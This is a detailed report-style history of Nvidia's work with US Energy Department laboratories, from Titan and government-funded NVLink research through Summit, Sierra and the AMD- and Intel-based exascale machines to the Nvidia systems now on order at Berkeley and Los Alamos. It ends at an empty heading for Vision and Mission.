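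The speedup depends heavily on the baseline. With Fermi, CAM-SE was 3.7 times as fast as the original program, 2.6 times as fast as the rewritten program on one processor, and 1.5 times as fast as the rewritten program on two. Much of the 3.7-fold speedup came from rewriting the program, which did not require a GPU, though a climate scientist might reasonably care most about the total.

On paper, a finished Titan node could do about five times as much arithmetic as an XE6 node and read memory about three times as fast. S3D and CAM-SE gained much less than those figures might suggest. LAMMPS gained more, probably because it did part of its work in single precision, where the K20X was three times as fast as in double. Its speedup of 7.4 was also for one favourable problem, a liquid crystal film. Most LAMMPS simulations ran two to three times as fast, according to OLCF.

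The sixth program, NRDF, which simulates how radiation carries energy, is missing from both sets of results. Its team moved one part to the GPU, where it ran up to twice as fast, but most of the program stayed on the processors. Overall, the tests support a gain of about two to four times for most of the programs that Oak Ridge prepared. This is substantial but far below the claims that critics were attacking, and the ratios do not account for the cost of a GPU compared with a second processor.

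Other users did use the GPUs. In a 2013 survey of 21 programming teams, about three quarters said their programs already used accelerators in some way, but 85% rated the effort needed to get good performance as moderate to high.

### What Nvidia did besides supplying chips

Cray was Oak Ridge's closest hardware partner. In a press release carried in HotHardware's *Cray to Upgrade Its XT5 "Jaguar" Supercomputer at ORNL* (2011), Nichols said that the laboratory and Cray had worked for several years on optimising the XK6, the model that became Titan. The XK6 descended from Red Storm, a machine Cray had developed with Sandia. Nvidia sold Kepler chips to customers in general, and Oak Ridge had to wait for them to reach the market. There is no sign that the laboratory influenced their design.

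Nvidia helped with Titan's software as well as supplying its chips. Each team in the readiness programme included an Nvidia developer and a Cray engineer. Oak Ridge also wanted an easier alternative to CUDA, in which programmers would add short notes, called directives, to ordinary code to mark the parts that should run on a GPU. No standard for these existed, so the laboratory worked with Nvidia, Cray and the compiler companies CAPS and PGI. This led to OpenACC, a shared set of directives that Huang announced in November 2011. S3D's developers used it to move their program to Titan.

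OpenACC is good evidence of joint work because Oak Ridge needed the software and helped bring it about. Nvidia was therefore a collaborator on Titan's software, though it was a supplier of the hardware. It also had a commercial reason to work on OpenACC, since easier programming would help it sell GPUs to other customers. It isn't clear who paid for its engineers' time. Oak Ridge ran Titan until August 2019, about a year after unveiling its successor, Summit.

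## Government-paid research and joint design: Summit and Sierra

In the summer of 2012, before Titan received its Kepler chips, the Energy Department agreed to pay Nvidia $12.4 million for processor research under a new programme called FastForward. Titan used chips that Nvidia was developing for customers in general, while FastForward paid for ideas that might take five to ten years to reach a product. This is the earliest contract in this history that the laboratories signed with Nvidia itself.

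### Paying for research before buying machines

The department wanted an exascale computer, but its electricity needs were a serious obstacle. An exaflop machine with Titan's efficiency would have drawn about 470 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. The research programmes aimed for 20 megawatts, according to *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, a retrospective by the department's Exascale Computing Project.

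The Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations*, which set FastForward's patent terms, warned that the wider market would drive innovation "in a direction that may not meet DOE's mission needs". The department still wanted technology that many other customers would buy, but it did not intend to pay for near-term work already in a company's product plans.

Companies sent in 26 proposals, and five won two-year contracts, as insideHPC's *Will FastForward Be Fast Enough?* (2012) reported. Four more rounds of research contracts followed.

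| Programme | Announced | Public money | Companies | Nvidia's subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | 5 | Processors |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | 5 | Connections for highly parallel processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | 5 | Nodes |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | 4 | Nvidia did not take part |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | 6 | Not specified in the announcement |

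Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward* lists the first round's awards by company. Nvidia received about a fifth of the money, slightly less than AMD and much less than Intel, which got $19 million. We have no comparable figures for Nvidia's later contracts.

PathForward funded AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia over three years. The government provided $258 million and the companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost, or at least $172 million, bringing the total to at least $430 million (Department of Energy, 2017). The programme later grew, and Kothe (2025), a former head of the Exascale Computing Project, put the public share at more than $280 million over four years.

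Under FastForward, a large company that paid the 40% share could also keep the patents on its inventions. The government got its usual licence and "march-in rights", which let it intervene if the company failed to put an invention to use. The company could also ask the government to hold back its technical data for up to five years, so that competitors could not copy the work immediately. If Nvidia paid exactly the minimum, it spent about $8.3 million of its own money on a project worth $20.7 million.

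The laboratories expected to receive only reports, not hardware or software. Their staff also gave the companies short sample programs, known as proxy apps, and met company researchers to discuss how new designs would run them, a practice called co-design. At Intel, for example, laboratory staff brought their programs to joint working sessions and ran them on simulated chips. We have no similarly detailed account of Nvidia's sessions.

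The six companies eventually completed all 267 PathForward milestones, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*. This suggests the contracts were well managed, but the value of the research is hard to judge from the public version, which omits the companies' confidential results. The retrospective traces AMD's combined processor and GPU, Cray's Slingshot network and Intel's DAOS storage software to the research programmes. For Nvidia, the best example comes from the company itself.

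### NVLink

According to Salian's *Innovation to Impact*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, sent the Energy Department a proposal in 2012 for a research project that became NVLink and NVSwitch. NVLink is a fast connection between chips in the same computer, and NVSwitch is a chip that joins many of these connections together. Salian does not name the programme, which may have been FastForward or DesignForward. FastForward awarded its contracts in 2012. DesignForward paid Nvidia for work on connections, and the department's *Statement of Considerations* for it also dates from 2012.

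The project addressed the slow connection between processor and GPU, which in Titan carried only 8 gigabytes a second. NVLink gives each chip several links, which a computer's designer can divide among the neighbouring chips. The V100, the GPU in Summit and Sierra, had six links, each carrying 25 gigabytes a second in each direction. In Summit, each GPU had two links to a processor and two to each of the two nearest GPUs. Data therefore travelled from processor to GPU at 50 gigabytes a second, about six times as fast as in Titan. The V100 could read its own memory at 900 gigabytes a second, though, so programmers still tried to keep data on the GPU.

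Nvidia announced NVLink in March 2014 and kept it proprietary, according to slides from MOREnet (2025), a Missouri education network. Four months earlier, Dally had welcomed the DesignForward contract as a chance to "enable an open ecosystem" for supercomputer connections, quoted in Berkeley Lab's *$25.4 Million for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013). He may have meant the networks between nodes, not the links inside them. Either way, the government's licence did not oblige Nvidia to open NVLink to competitors.

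### One competition for three laboratories

The laboratories first bought NVLink on a large scale through CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. Each of the three needed a new supercomputer, and they held a single competition. They issued a joint request for proposals on 6 January 2014 and received bids six weeks later, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne, and Livermore (CORAL)*. More than 100 of their experts evaluated the bids.

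Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs so trouble with one technology would not affect both of the Office of Science's largest machines. Livermore chose the same design as Oak Ridge, and Argonne later chose one from Intel. *CORAL Signals New Dawn for Exascale Ambitions* (Hemsoth, 2014) describes the winning design as a shake-up when the direction of large supercomputers had seemed settled.

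The department announced $325 million in November 2014 for Summit, at Oak Ridge, and Sierra, at Livermore. Burt (2014), in *IBM, Nvidia Get $325 Million to Build 2 Supercomputers*, reported that the money went to IBM, Nvidia and Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. But IBM held the contract, as the title of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore signs contract with IBM* indicates. IBM supplied the complete systems, including the storage and the Power9 processors. Nvidia supplied the GPUs, and Mellanox the InfiniBand network between nodes. (Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020.)

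In the purchase itself, Nvidia was again a supplier to the seller, now IBM, as it had been to Cray, but the technical relationship was closer. IBM, unlike Intel, built NVLink connections directly into its processors, so the machine's main selling point depended on IBM and Nvidia designing their chips to fit together.

### What the $325 million covered

On the day of the CORAL announcement, the department also announced almost $100 million for FastForward 2, and Burt added the two sums to get $425 million. That total is correct, but it combines $325 million for two computers that had to work with funding for research that might never lead to a computer.

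Non-recurring engineering falls between the two. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, explained in the Exascale Computing Project's retrospective that it is tied to a particular system, whereas the longer-term research explores ideas that might not end up in a machine.

It isn't clear how much non-recurring engineering the laboratories paid for on Summit and Sierra, or whether the $325 million included it. Later documents separate this engineering from the purchase of the machines. The Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* for CORAL-2, the next joint purchase, sets special patent terms for it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF 6 Draft Non Recurring Engineering Subcontract* (2024), for a more recent machine, provides for a fixed-price contract for this work and for support from the supplier's engineers. A supercomputer's published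 price may therefore leave out part of what the government pays the supplier.

### The two machines

Summit and Sierra used the same processors, GPUs and type of network, but each Summit node had more GPUs. The speeds below are in double precision.

| | Summit | Sierra |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and main use | Oak Ridge, open science | Livermore, nuclear weapons |
| Nodes | 4,608 | 4,320 |
| V100 GPUs per node | 6 | 4 |
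| V100 GPUs in total | 27,648 | 17,280 |
| Processor to each GPU, one direction | 50 gigabytes a second | 75 gigabytes a second |
| Theoretical peak | 201 petaflops | 126 petaflops |
| TOP500, June 2018 | 1st, 122.3 petaflops | 3rd, 71.6 petaflops |
| TOP500, November 2018 | 1st, 143.5 petaflops | 2nd, 94.6 petaflops |

In its 2014 fact sheet, Livermore had promised 150 petaflops from each. Summit well exceeded this, while Sierra fell short. However, Sierra had only four GPUs in each node, so each GPU could have three NVLink connections to its processor instead of two, which helps programs that often move data between the two chips.

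In November 2018, Summit drew about 9.8 megawatts during the TOP500 test and performed almost seven times as many operations per watt as Titan. An exaflop machine with the same efficiency would still have needed about 68 megawatts, more than three times the research programmes' target. Oak Ridge ran Summit until November 2024.

### Company engineers at the laboratories

In July 2015, IBM, Nvidia and the two laboratories announced a centre of excellence at Livermore and another at Oak Ridge. The centres were to prepare scientific programs for machines that were still two years away. They were part of IBM's contract with the department, according to *IBM, Nvidia rev their HPC engines in next-gen supercomputer push* (Noyes, 2015). The help of Nvidia's engineers was therefore included in the purchase, whereas we don't know who paid for their work on Titan.

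At Oak Ridge, 13 teams joined a new version of the readiness programme that had prepared software for Titan. A typical team first measured where its program spent most of its time, then rewrote those parts for the GPU and checked that the answers were still correct. If a compiler or mathematical library caused a problem, the company's engineers could take it directly to the colleagues who maintained that software. From about the end of 2016, teams could test their work on small computers with the previous generation of IBM and Nvidia chips, already connected by NVLink.

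Livermore had an additional difficulty because much of its weapons software was classified. Engineers without a security clearance could work only on unclassified programs, including simplified ones that performed similar calculations. An improvement to a simplified program helped only if the laboratory's own staff could apply it to the classified one.

### Tensor Cores and half precision

The V100 also had 640 Tensor Cores, new units for multiplying tables of numbers. In one clock cycle, a Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of half-precision (16-bit) numbers and adds the result to a third table, which can be in single precision (32-bit). That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. With the chip running at about 1.53 billion cycles a second, the theoretical speed is

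640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second,

or about 16 times its double-precision speed. All of Summit's GPUs together could in theory do more than three exaflops of this arithmetic, although the machine was far from exascale on the TOP500 test.

Scientists quickly found uses for the new units. Five of the six finalists for the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing, used Tensor Cores, three of them for machine learning (*Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs*, 2018). Two teams that had used Summit shared the prize, one for genomics and the other for detecting extreme weather.

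### Comparing genomes

The genomics team wanted to find combinations of genetic variants that might contribute to conditions such as chronic pain and opioid addiction. A variant may have little effect alone but matter when it occurs with another, so testing variants one at a time can miss it. In *Attacking the opioid epidemic*, Joubert, Weighill and colleagues (2018) dealt with the huge number of combinations by turning the comparisons into matrix multiplication.

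In a simplified version, suppose *x*<sub>pi</sub> is 1 if person *p* has variant *i*, and 0 otherwise. The number of people who have both variants *i* and *j* is then

*c*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> *x*<sub>pi</sub> *x*<sub>pj</sub>.

The values form a matrix *X*, with a row for each person and a column for each variant. The single product *X*<sup>T</sup>*X* contains the counts for every pair of variants, and Tensor Cores are built for matrix multiplication.

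Half precision represents whole numbers exactly up to 2,048, and the inputs here are only zeros and ones. Single precision, which holds the running totals, represents them exactly up to about 16.8 million, more than the number of people in almost any genetic study. The lower precision therefore makes the counting faster without reducing accuracy, which is rarely true of physics simulations.

The program, CoMet, reached 2.3 exaops (2.3 quintillion operations a second) in mixed precision and made nearly 300 quadrillion comparisons a second. At that rate, Summit could compare every pair of variants in a study of 10,000 people and 10 million variants in about two seconds. Comparing every group of three would take more than two months, so scientists would still have to narrow the search.

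Joubert and colleagues also reported performance 10,000 to 100,000 times that of comparable work. Much of that gain presumably came from using thousands of GPUs at once, so it doesn't measure the advantage of one GPU over one processor. The speed helps researchers find combinations of variants that might cause addiction, but they still have to test whether those combinations do.

### Finding storms in climate simulations

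The second team trained a neural network to find tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain. Its members came from Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Nvidia, which employed six of the 12 authors. Their shared authorship is strong evidence of joint scientific work, which a purchase contract alone would not show.

*Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (Kurth, Luehr and colleagues, 2018) used about 63,000 snapshots from a climate simulation. Each contained 16 quantities, such as temperature, wind and water vapour, on a global grid of 1,152 × 768 points. The team trained a network to label every point as cyclone, atmospheric river or background, using 80% of the snapshots for training and splitting the rest equally between validation and testing.

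About 98.2% of the points were background, so a network could be 98.2% accurate without finding a single storm. To correct for this, the team gave more weight to errors on the rare classes. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency made training numerically unstable, especially in half precision, because the errors differed too much in size. Using the inverse square root of the frequency solved the problem. Unlike in the genomics work, the researchers had to adapt their method to half precision.

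During training, each GPU worked on different snapshots and then shared its proposed corrections to the neural network with all the others. The team first combined the corrections from the six GPUs in each node over NVLink, then exchanged the results over the slower network between nodes. It also let each step use the previous step's corrections, so GPUs spent less time waiting. In the team's tests, this barely changed how well the neural network learned.

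The training ran on 27,360 GPUs at 325.8 petaflops in single precision and 999 petaflops in half precision, with a peak of 1.13 exaflops. Half precision was thus about three times as fast. The Tensor Cores were rated at about eight times the speed of the chip's single-precision units, but the time needed to fetch data from memory limited parts of the training. A year later, another team on Summit sustained 1.54 exaflops with a different scientific network (*Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems*, 2019).

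The record run tested speed. To check that the network learned properly, Kurth and colleagues trained it for a little over two hours on at most 1,024 nodes, or 6,144 GPUs. The better of their two networks scored 73%, calculated as the area that both the network and the reference labels marked as a storm, divided by the total area that either marked. Older software, rather than experts, had produced those labels, so the score shows how well the network reproduced an existing method, including any mistakes in it.

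### Would Nvidia have built the same chips anyway?

NVLink is the best evidence that public money shaped Nvidia's products. Dally proposed the project in 2012, when few AI customers needed large groups of GPUs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that did much to start the deep-learning boom that year, was trained on two gaming cards. But the laboratories already needed thousands of GPUs to work together and knew from Titan that slow connections were a problem. They later bought almost 45,000 V100s with NVLink for Summit and Sierra alone.

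Salian reports the link between the proposal and the product but does not say how much of the development the government paid for. Nvidia was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development by then, so FastForward's $12.4 million over two years was about half a per cent of that spending. A small contract can still matter if it lets researchers start work that their product managers would not yet fund. Matthew Bolitho, a director of architecture at Nvidia, described PathForward similarly in the Exascale Computing Project's retrospective, saying it let the company start at once on technologies it had been considering for later. By his account, public money affected the timing of Nvidia's work more than its content.

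The AI market would very probably have created demand for something like NVLink a few years later. NVIDIA (2025) began its explanation of what such connections must do with the needs of very large AI models. By then, the company was linking 72 GPUs, each with 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, six times the V100's.

Tensor Cores are much weaker evidence of government influence. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) attributed such hardware to growing markets for AI, such as software for self-driving cars, and noted that it was still unclear how traditional scientific programs could use it. Google had already built its own matrix chips for AI. There is no sign that the laboratories asked for Tensor Cores, although they found good scientific uses for them.

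The V100's double-precision units are a better example of a feature that Nvidia would not have built for AI. They ran at half the chip's single-precision speed, far faster than games or neural networks required. Scientific customers wanted them, but those customers included universities and companies as well as the national laboratories, and Nvidia may have built the units simply to sell all of these customers more chips.

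The Energy Department probably helped Nvidia develop NVLink earlier than it would have for AI customers alone, and gave the technology an important early market. The contracts did not commit the department to Nvidia. Nvidia completed its PathForward research, but The Next Platform reported that Cray won all three of the first exascale contracts, with designs that used other companies' GPUs.

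## Exascale contracts lost and smaller machines won, 2018 to 2024

None of the first three exascale supercomputers in the United States uses Nvidia GPUs. Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore use AMD's, and Aurora at Argonne uses Intel's. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all received public money for exascale research through PathForward. The Energy Department announced the Frontier contract less than a year after Oak Ridge unveiled Summit, which used Nvidia GPUs.

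Nvidia still supplied chips for smaller supercomputers at Berkeley, Argonne and Los Alamos between 2021 and 2024. Whether the partnership was continuous depends on what else Nvidia did for those machines.

### Who won, and the reasons the laboratories gave

| | Aurora | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract announced | March 2019 | May 2019 | August 2019 (chips named March 2020) |
| Value | More than $500 million | More than $600 million | $600 million |
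| Planned arrival | 2021 | 2021 | Early 2023 |
| First above one exaflop on the TOP500 | May 2024 | May 2022 | November 2024 |
| Accelerators | About 63,700 Intel GPU Max | About 38,400 AMD MI250X | About 45,000 AMD MI300A |

Argonne chose Intel in the original CORAL competition, when it had to pick a different design from Oak Ridge's. Aurora was then to be a 180-petaflop machine, according to Route Fifty's *Energy plans delivery of first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Intel later cancelled the processor it had planned to use, and the Energy Department changed the order to an exascale machine. Intel remained the contractor, with Cray as its subcontractor (ALCF's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer*). The design that won at Oak Ridge used Nvidia's chips, which all but ruled them out at Argonne, so it is a little misleading to count Aurora as a contract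 that Nvidia lost in 2019.

Frontier and El Capitan came from CORAL-2, a new joint competition that opened in 2018. OLCF's *No scaling back* (2019) gives Frontier's price, speed and parts, but no reason for preferring AMD. The price covered both the system and "technology development". AnandTech's *US Dept of Energy Announces Frontier Supercomputer* divided it into more than $500 million for the machine and $100 million for research and development, so research and development made up about a sixth of the published price.

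Livermore chose the chips for El Capitan later. It announced the machine with Cray in August 2019 without specifying the processors or GPUs (Smith, *El Capitan Supercomputer Detailed*, 2020). In March 2020, after HPE had bought Cray, it named AMD as the supplier of both. El Capitan also serves Sandia and Los Alamos (Free Malaysia Today, *HP, AMD win US$600 mil nuclear supercomputer deal*, 2020), so all three weapons laboratories now run some of their largest simulations on AMD chips.

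Bronis de Supinski of Livermore gave the only specific public reason for any of these choices. He told Tech Monitor that the laboratory had compared the options available in time and expected AMD's processors to offer "by far the best value to the government" on Livermore's workload. In US public purchasing, "best value" means weighing quality against price instead of taking the cheapest bid. De Supinski did not name the other options, and Livermore did not publish the performance estimates. Nvidia's chips were very probably among the alternatives, but we can't tell how close the decision was.

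AMD also made both ordinary processors and GPUs, an advantage Nvidia could not match at the time. El Capitan's MI300A puts the two in one package with shared memory, so programs don't have to copy data between them. Nvidia didn't announce Grace, its first processor for large servers, until 2021.

Livermore said it was buying AMD's standard products, not custom chips, according to The Next Platform's *Lawrence Livermore’s “El Capitan” To Take AMD’s Instinct APU Mainstream*. Government-funded research had contributed to the combined chip, so the department could now buy it as an ordinary product.

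The suppliers delivered all three machines late. Aurora took longest, but Frontier and El Capitan were faster than promised. El Capitan's theoretical peak is 2.8 exaflops, above the 2 exaflops given in the Exascale Computing Project's *Livermore and HPE to Partner with AMD on El Capitan*.

### Moving programs away from CUDA

The new machines created a problem for laboratory scientists, who had spent years preparing programs for Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips, so a team that wanted to use Frontier had to replace the CUDA parts of its program. Aurora required another change.

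The most direct way to move a CUDA program to Frontier or El Capitan was to use HIP, AMD's close imitation of CUDA. In the heat calculation described earlier, the CUDA version reserves GPU memory with the command `cudaMalloc`, and the HIP version uses `hipMalloc`. Most other commands also differ only in name, so a tool can translate much of the program automatically. HIP programs can also run on Nvidia's chips, where HIP passes the commands to CUDA. HIP is part of ROCm, the open-source software that AMD (2020) announced for El Capitan.

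Some problems remain after the names have changed. Nvidia's GPUs handle numbers in groups of 32, but the AMD chips in Frontier and El Capitan use groups of 64. If a program adds up the numbers in each group and assumes there are 32, it may leave out half of them. Teams also need AMD's versions of any mathematical libraries they use, and must retune the program because the chips have different amounts of fast memory.

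Intel's preferred language for Aurora was SYCL, an open standard that looks less like CUDA. A team that wanted to use Nvidia, AMD and Intel machines could therefore end up maintaining three versions of every important calculation and making each correction to the physics in all three.

Sandia's Kokkos and Livermore's RAJA avoid this by adding a layer between the scientific program and the chip. With Kokkos, the team writes the heat formula once, in ordinary C++, and uses Kokkos to apply it to a million squares. When the team compiles the program for an Nvidia machine, Kokkos translates this instruction into CUDA. It produces HIP for AMD, SYCL for Intel, and, for an ordinary processor, a loop that several cores share.

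Kokkos also controls how the data is arranged in memory. Suppose the program stores ten quantities, such as temperature and density, for each square. A processor core usually works through the squares one after another, so it helps to keep all ten quantities for a square together. On a GPU, neighbouring threads read the same quantity for neighbouring squares at the same time, so it is faster to store all the temperatures in a row, followed by all the densities. Kokkos can use the right order for each chip without any change to the formula.

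RAJA requires fewer changes to the existing program. Programmers keep their own data structures and convert one loop at a time, adding a short "policy" that determines how the loop runs on each chip. This suits Livermore's large, old weapons codes, which the laboratory cannot stop using during a rewrite.

Livermore tested RAJA on three of its large production codes before El Capitan arrived. In results published in 2019, the codes ran 12, 13 and 17 times as fast on nodes with GPUs as on nodes with only ordinary processors, using the same source code for both. The results showed that portable code could benefit from GPUs, but they did not measure how much speed the codes gave up for portability by not using CUDA directly.

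The Energy Department's atmosphere model SCREAM, which uses Kokkos, has run on both Summit's Nvidia chips and Frontier's AMD chips. On Frontier it simulated more than a year of global weather per day, with grid points about 3 kilometres apart. But its developers first had to spend several years rewriting a Fortran program in C++.

There is no good overall figure for what the change of chip maker cost. The Exascale Computing Project spent about $1.8 billion, but that also covered new scientific software and research contracts with companies. Experience with Titan suggests a rough lower estimate of about five to seven person-months per program. Each program took two person-years on Titan, but 70–80% of that went into reorganising code, which remains useful on any GPU, so teams would have to repeat only the rest. New compilers with many faults, or a machine that arrived three years late, could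 easily raise the figure.

This work also gave the laboratories more freedom to choose their next machines, because a program that runs on three companies' chips ties them less closely to any one supplier. That helped AMD and Intel at first, but it also makes it easier for the laboratories to go back to Nvidia.

### Perlmutter at Berkeley

Berkeley announced its $146 million contract with Cray for Perlmutter in October 2018, before any of the three exascale contracts in the table. The machine serves thousands of Office of Science researchers in fields from fusion to cosmology. It began operating in 2021 and now has 7,168 Nvidia A100 GPUs, four to a node. Another 3,072 nodes have only CPUs, for the many programs that still could not make good use of a GPU. Perlmutter's successor, Doudna, will also use Nvidia's chips.

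In 2019 Berkeley signed a separate contract under which Nvidia would add support for OpenMP to its compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip. OpenMP is a set of directives similar to OpenACC, which Nvidia and Oak Ridge had helped create for Titan, but AMD and Intel support OpenMP more fully. The contract covered non-recurring engineering, or one-time development work, and Nvidia could then offer the feature to everyone.

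The contract is the best evidence from these years that Nvidia did more for a laboratory than supply chips. It was a slightly odd agreement for Nvidia to make, because programs written with OpenMP are easier to move to its competitors' GPUs.

### Polaris at Argonne

Argonne announced Polaris in August 2021, the year Aurora was originally due. HPE built it with 560 nodes and 2,240 Nvidia A100 GPUs. One of its main purposes was to let researchers prepare for Aurora, even though Aurora would use Intel's GPUs. Teams could test on Polaris whether their programs divided work well among thousands of GPUs, and programs written with Kokkos or OpenMP would need less adjustment for Intel's chips.

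The laboratory had been training Aurora's future users since at least 2019, as ALCF's *Next Stop* (2020) describes. Without Polaris, many would have had no large GPU machine at Argonne for several years. Nvidia seems to have made a normal sale through HPE, but the sale filled a gap left by a competitor's delay.

### Venado at Los Alamos

Los Alamos committed to Nvidia much earlier in a product's life. When Nvidia announced the Grace processor in April 2021, the laboratory was one of the first two customers to announce plans for a supercomputer using it. HPE delivered the machine, Venado, in 2024. It has 2,560 GH200 superchips, each joining a Grace processor to a Hopper GPU, and 920 units that contain only Grace processors.

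Los Alamos wanted fast access to memory because its weapons simulations often jump between scattered pieces of data. Venado also improves on the link between processor and GPU, which was slow in Titan. Perlmutter and Polaris, though newer than Summit, had slower links because their AMD processors lacked NVLink. Data reached each of their GPUs through a standard connection at about 32 gigabytes a second, compared with 50 in Summit and 450 in Venado.

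The laboratory first used Venado for unclassified science and AI. In 2025 it moved the machine to a classified network, where weapons researchers can use OpenAI's models. Nvidia and Los Alamos worked closely to prepare for Grace, but no published account identifies a chip feature that Nvidia changed at the laboratory's request. By the standard set out earlier, Venado is therefore weaker evidence of co-design than NVLink.

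### Networks

All six machines in this section use Slingshot, a network that Cray developed and HPE now sells, according to the June 2026 TOP500 data compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). Nvidia therefore did not supply the networks for these machines, though it might have expected to sell the laboratories both GPUs and networks after buying the network maker Mellanox.

Nvidia still had a small part in some of these machines' networks. Slingshot-10, the version listed in Polaris's TOP500 entry, used Mellanox cards to connect each node to HPE's switches, but the next version used HPE's own cards. Los Alamos has also worked with Nvidia on BlueField, a network card with its own processor cores, which can take over tasks such as organising data on its way to storage. That was a research project, and none of these machines used BlueField as its main network.

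### Where the machines stand now

China's LineShine leads the November 2026 TOP500, with El Capitan second, Frontier third and Aurora fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The table gives November positions for El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora but June positions for the Nvidia machines. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a new AMD machine for the Energy Department, entered the November list at number 14, so the Nvidia machines have probably each slipped by at least one place.

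| Machine | GPU maker | Position | Speed in petaflops | Power in megawatts | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD | 2 (November 2026) | 1,809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier | AMD | 3 (November 2026) | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | Intel | 4 (November 2026) | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| Venado | Nvidia | 26 (June 2026) | 98.5 | 1.7 | 59 |
| Perlmutter | Nvidia | 34 (June 2026) | 79.2 | 2.9 | 27 |
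| Polaris | Nvidia | 83 (June 2026) | 25.8 | Not given | Not given |

The AMD machines met the department's efficiency target for its research programmes, 20 megawatts per exaflop. At their measured efficiency, El Capitan would need about 16 megawatts per exaflop and Frontier 18, while Aurora would need 38.

Frontier is 17 times as fast as Perlmutter on the main TOP500 test, but only about seven times as fast on HPCG, a companion test that depends heavily on fetching numbers from memory. Frontier reached 14.05 petaflops on HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), against 1.9 for Perlmutter in the full TOP500 results. Frontier also has more than five times as many GPUs, so a scientist whose program mostly waits for memory would gain much less per GPU from it than the main ranking suggests. These results don't cleanly compare AMD with Nvidia, since Frontier's GPUs are newer and each contains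 two chips.

Germany's JUPITER Booster reached exascale with Nvidia's GH200 superchips and InfiniBand. It ranks fifth, with exactly one exaflop, and at 63 gigaflops per watt it is slightly more efficient than El Capitan. But its chips did not exist when Oak Ridge and Livermore chose AMD, so JUPITER doesn't show that they chose badly.

### Lost supplier or constant collaborator?

Nvidia lost its leading position by both contract value and speed. The three exascale contracts came to at least $1.7 billion, almost 12 times the value of Perlmutter's, though this overstates what AMD and Intel earned from chips because the contracts also paid for cabinets, networks, storage and development. Together, the exascale machines are about 20 times as fast on the TOP500 test as Perlmutter, Polaris and Venado combined. AMD's success continued after El Capitan through a $1 billion deal with the department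 for two machines, the first of which is Lux.

Nvidia's work with the laboratories arguably continued without a break, because its projects overlapped. When the department announced the Frontier contract, Nvidia was doing PathForward research and Berkeley was paying the company to improve its compilers. Summit ran at Oak Ridge until November 2024, by which time Polaris and Venado were in use. The laboratories had a large Nvidia machine in every year from 2018 to 2024, and for at least the first few of those years they also had development contracts with the company.

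That is enough to support Nvidia's claim to have kept working with the laboratories, but it does not make the company their main partner. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise ushers in new era* (2022) credited Frontier to an "ongoing public and private partnership" that included AMD, a claim about as justified as Nvidia's about Summit. The department had deliberately paid several competing companies for research and then bought from whichever offered the best machine. Nvidia therefore had a continuous relationship but no guarantee of the largest orders. There is also less evidence of joint development after PathForward ended, when Nvidia's most visible role was supplying chips for machines that HPE sold.

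## Machines on order at Berkeley and Los Alamos: Doudna, Vision and Mission

Berkeley and Los Alamos both chose Nvidia again for their next large machines, Doudna at Berkeley and Vision and Mission at Los Alamos. All three will use Vera Rubin, which combines Nvidia's Vera processor with its Rubin GPU. The labs are buying the machines in the conventional way, through a computer manufacturer, but Nvidia is supplying more of the parts than it did for Perlmutter. Vision and Mission will have Nvidia's processors, GPUs and InfiniBand network.

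| | Doudna | Vision | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Dell | HPE | HPE |
| Announced | May 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Main use | Open science at Berkeley | Open science and AI at Los Alamos | Classified weapons work at Los Alamos |
| Promised performance | More than 10 times Perlmutter's | Figures per chip only | Figures per chip only |
| Planned date | Late 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Originally late 2027, now 2027 or 2028 |
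| Status in early December 2026 | Test system delivered, no report of the full machine arriving | On order | On order, with a first part due by the end of the year |

### Doudna

Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the Doudna supercomputer at Berkeley on 29 May 2025. It is named after Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley biochemist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for her work on gene editing. MeriTalk described a contract between the Energy Department, Dell and Nvidia, but Berkeley Lab (2025) announced a contract with Dell alone, so Nvidia is again a supplier to the company selling the machine.

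About 11,000 researchers will use Doudna, according to The Express Tribune (2025). They will run simulations and train AI models for work ranging from fusion and astronomy to drug discovery. The department's research network will connect the machine to scientific instruments, so scientists could analyse data while an experiment is still running.

Berkeley received a small test system, Cech, in January 2026. It has 72 processors and 144 GPUs from the generation before Vera Rubin. Dell and laboratory staff use it to practise assembling and installing the equipment. In March, Berkeley Lab (2026) still planned to deploy the full machine in late 2026. That left little room for delay, because Nvidia did not expect manufacturers to start offering its Vera Rubin systems for research centres until the fourth quarter.

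### Vision and Mission

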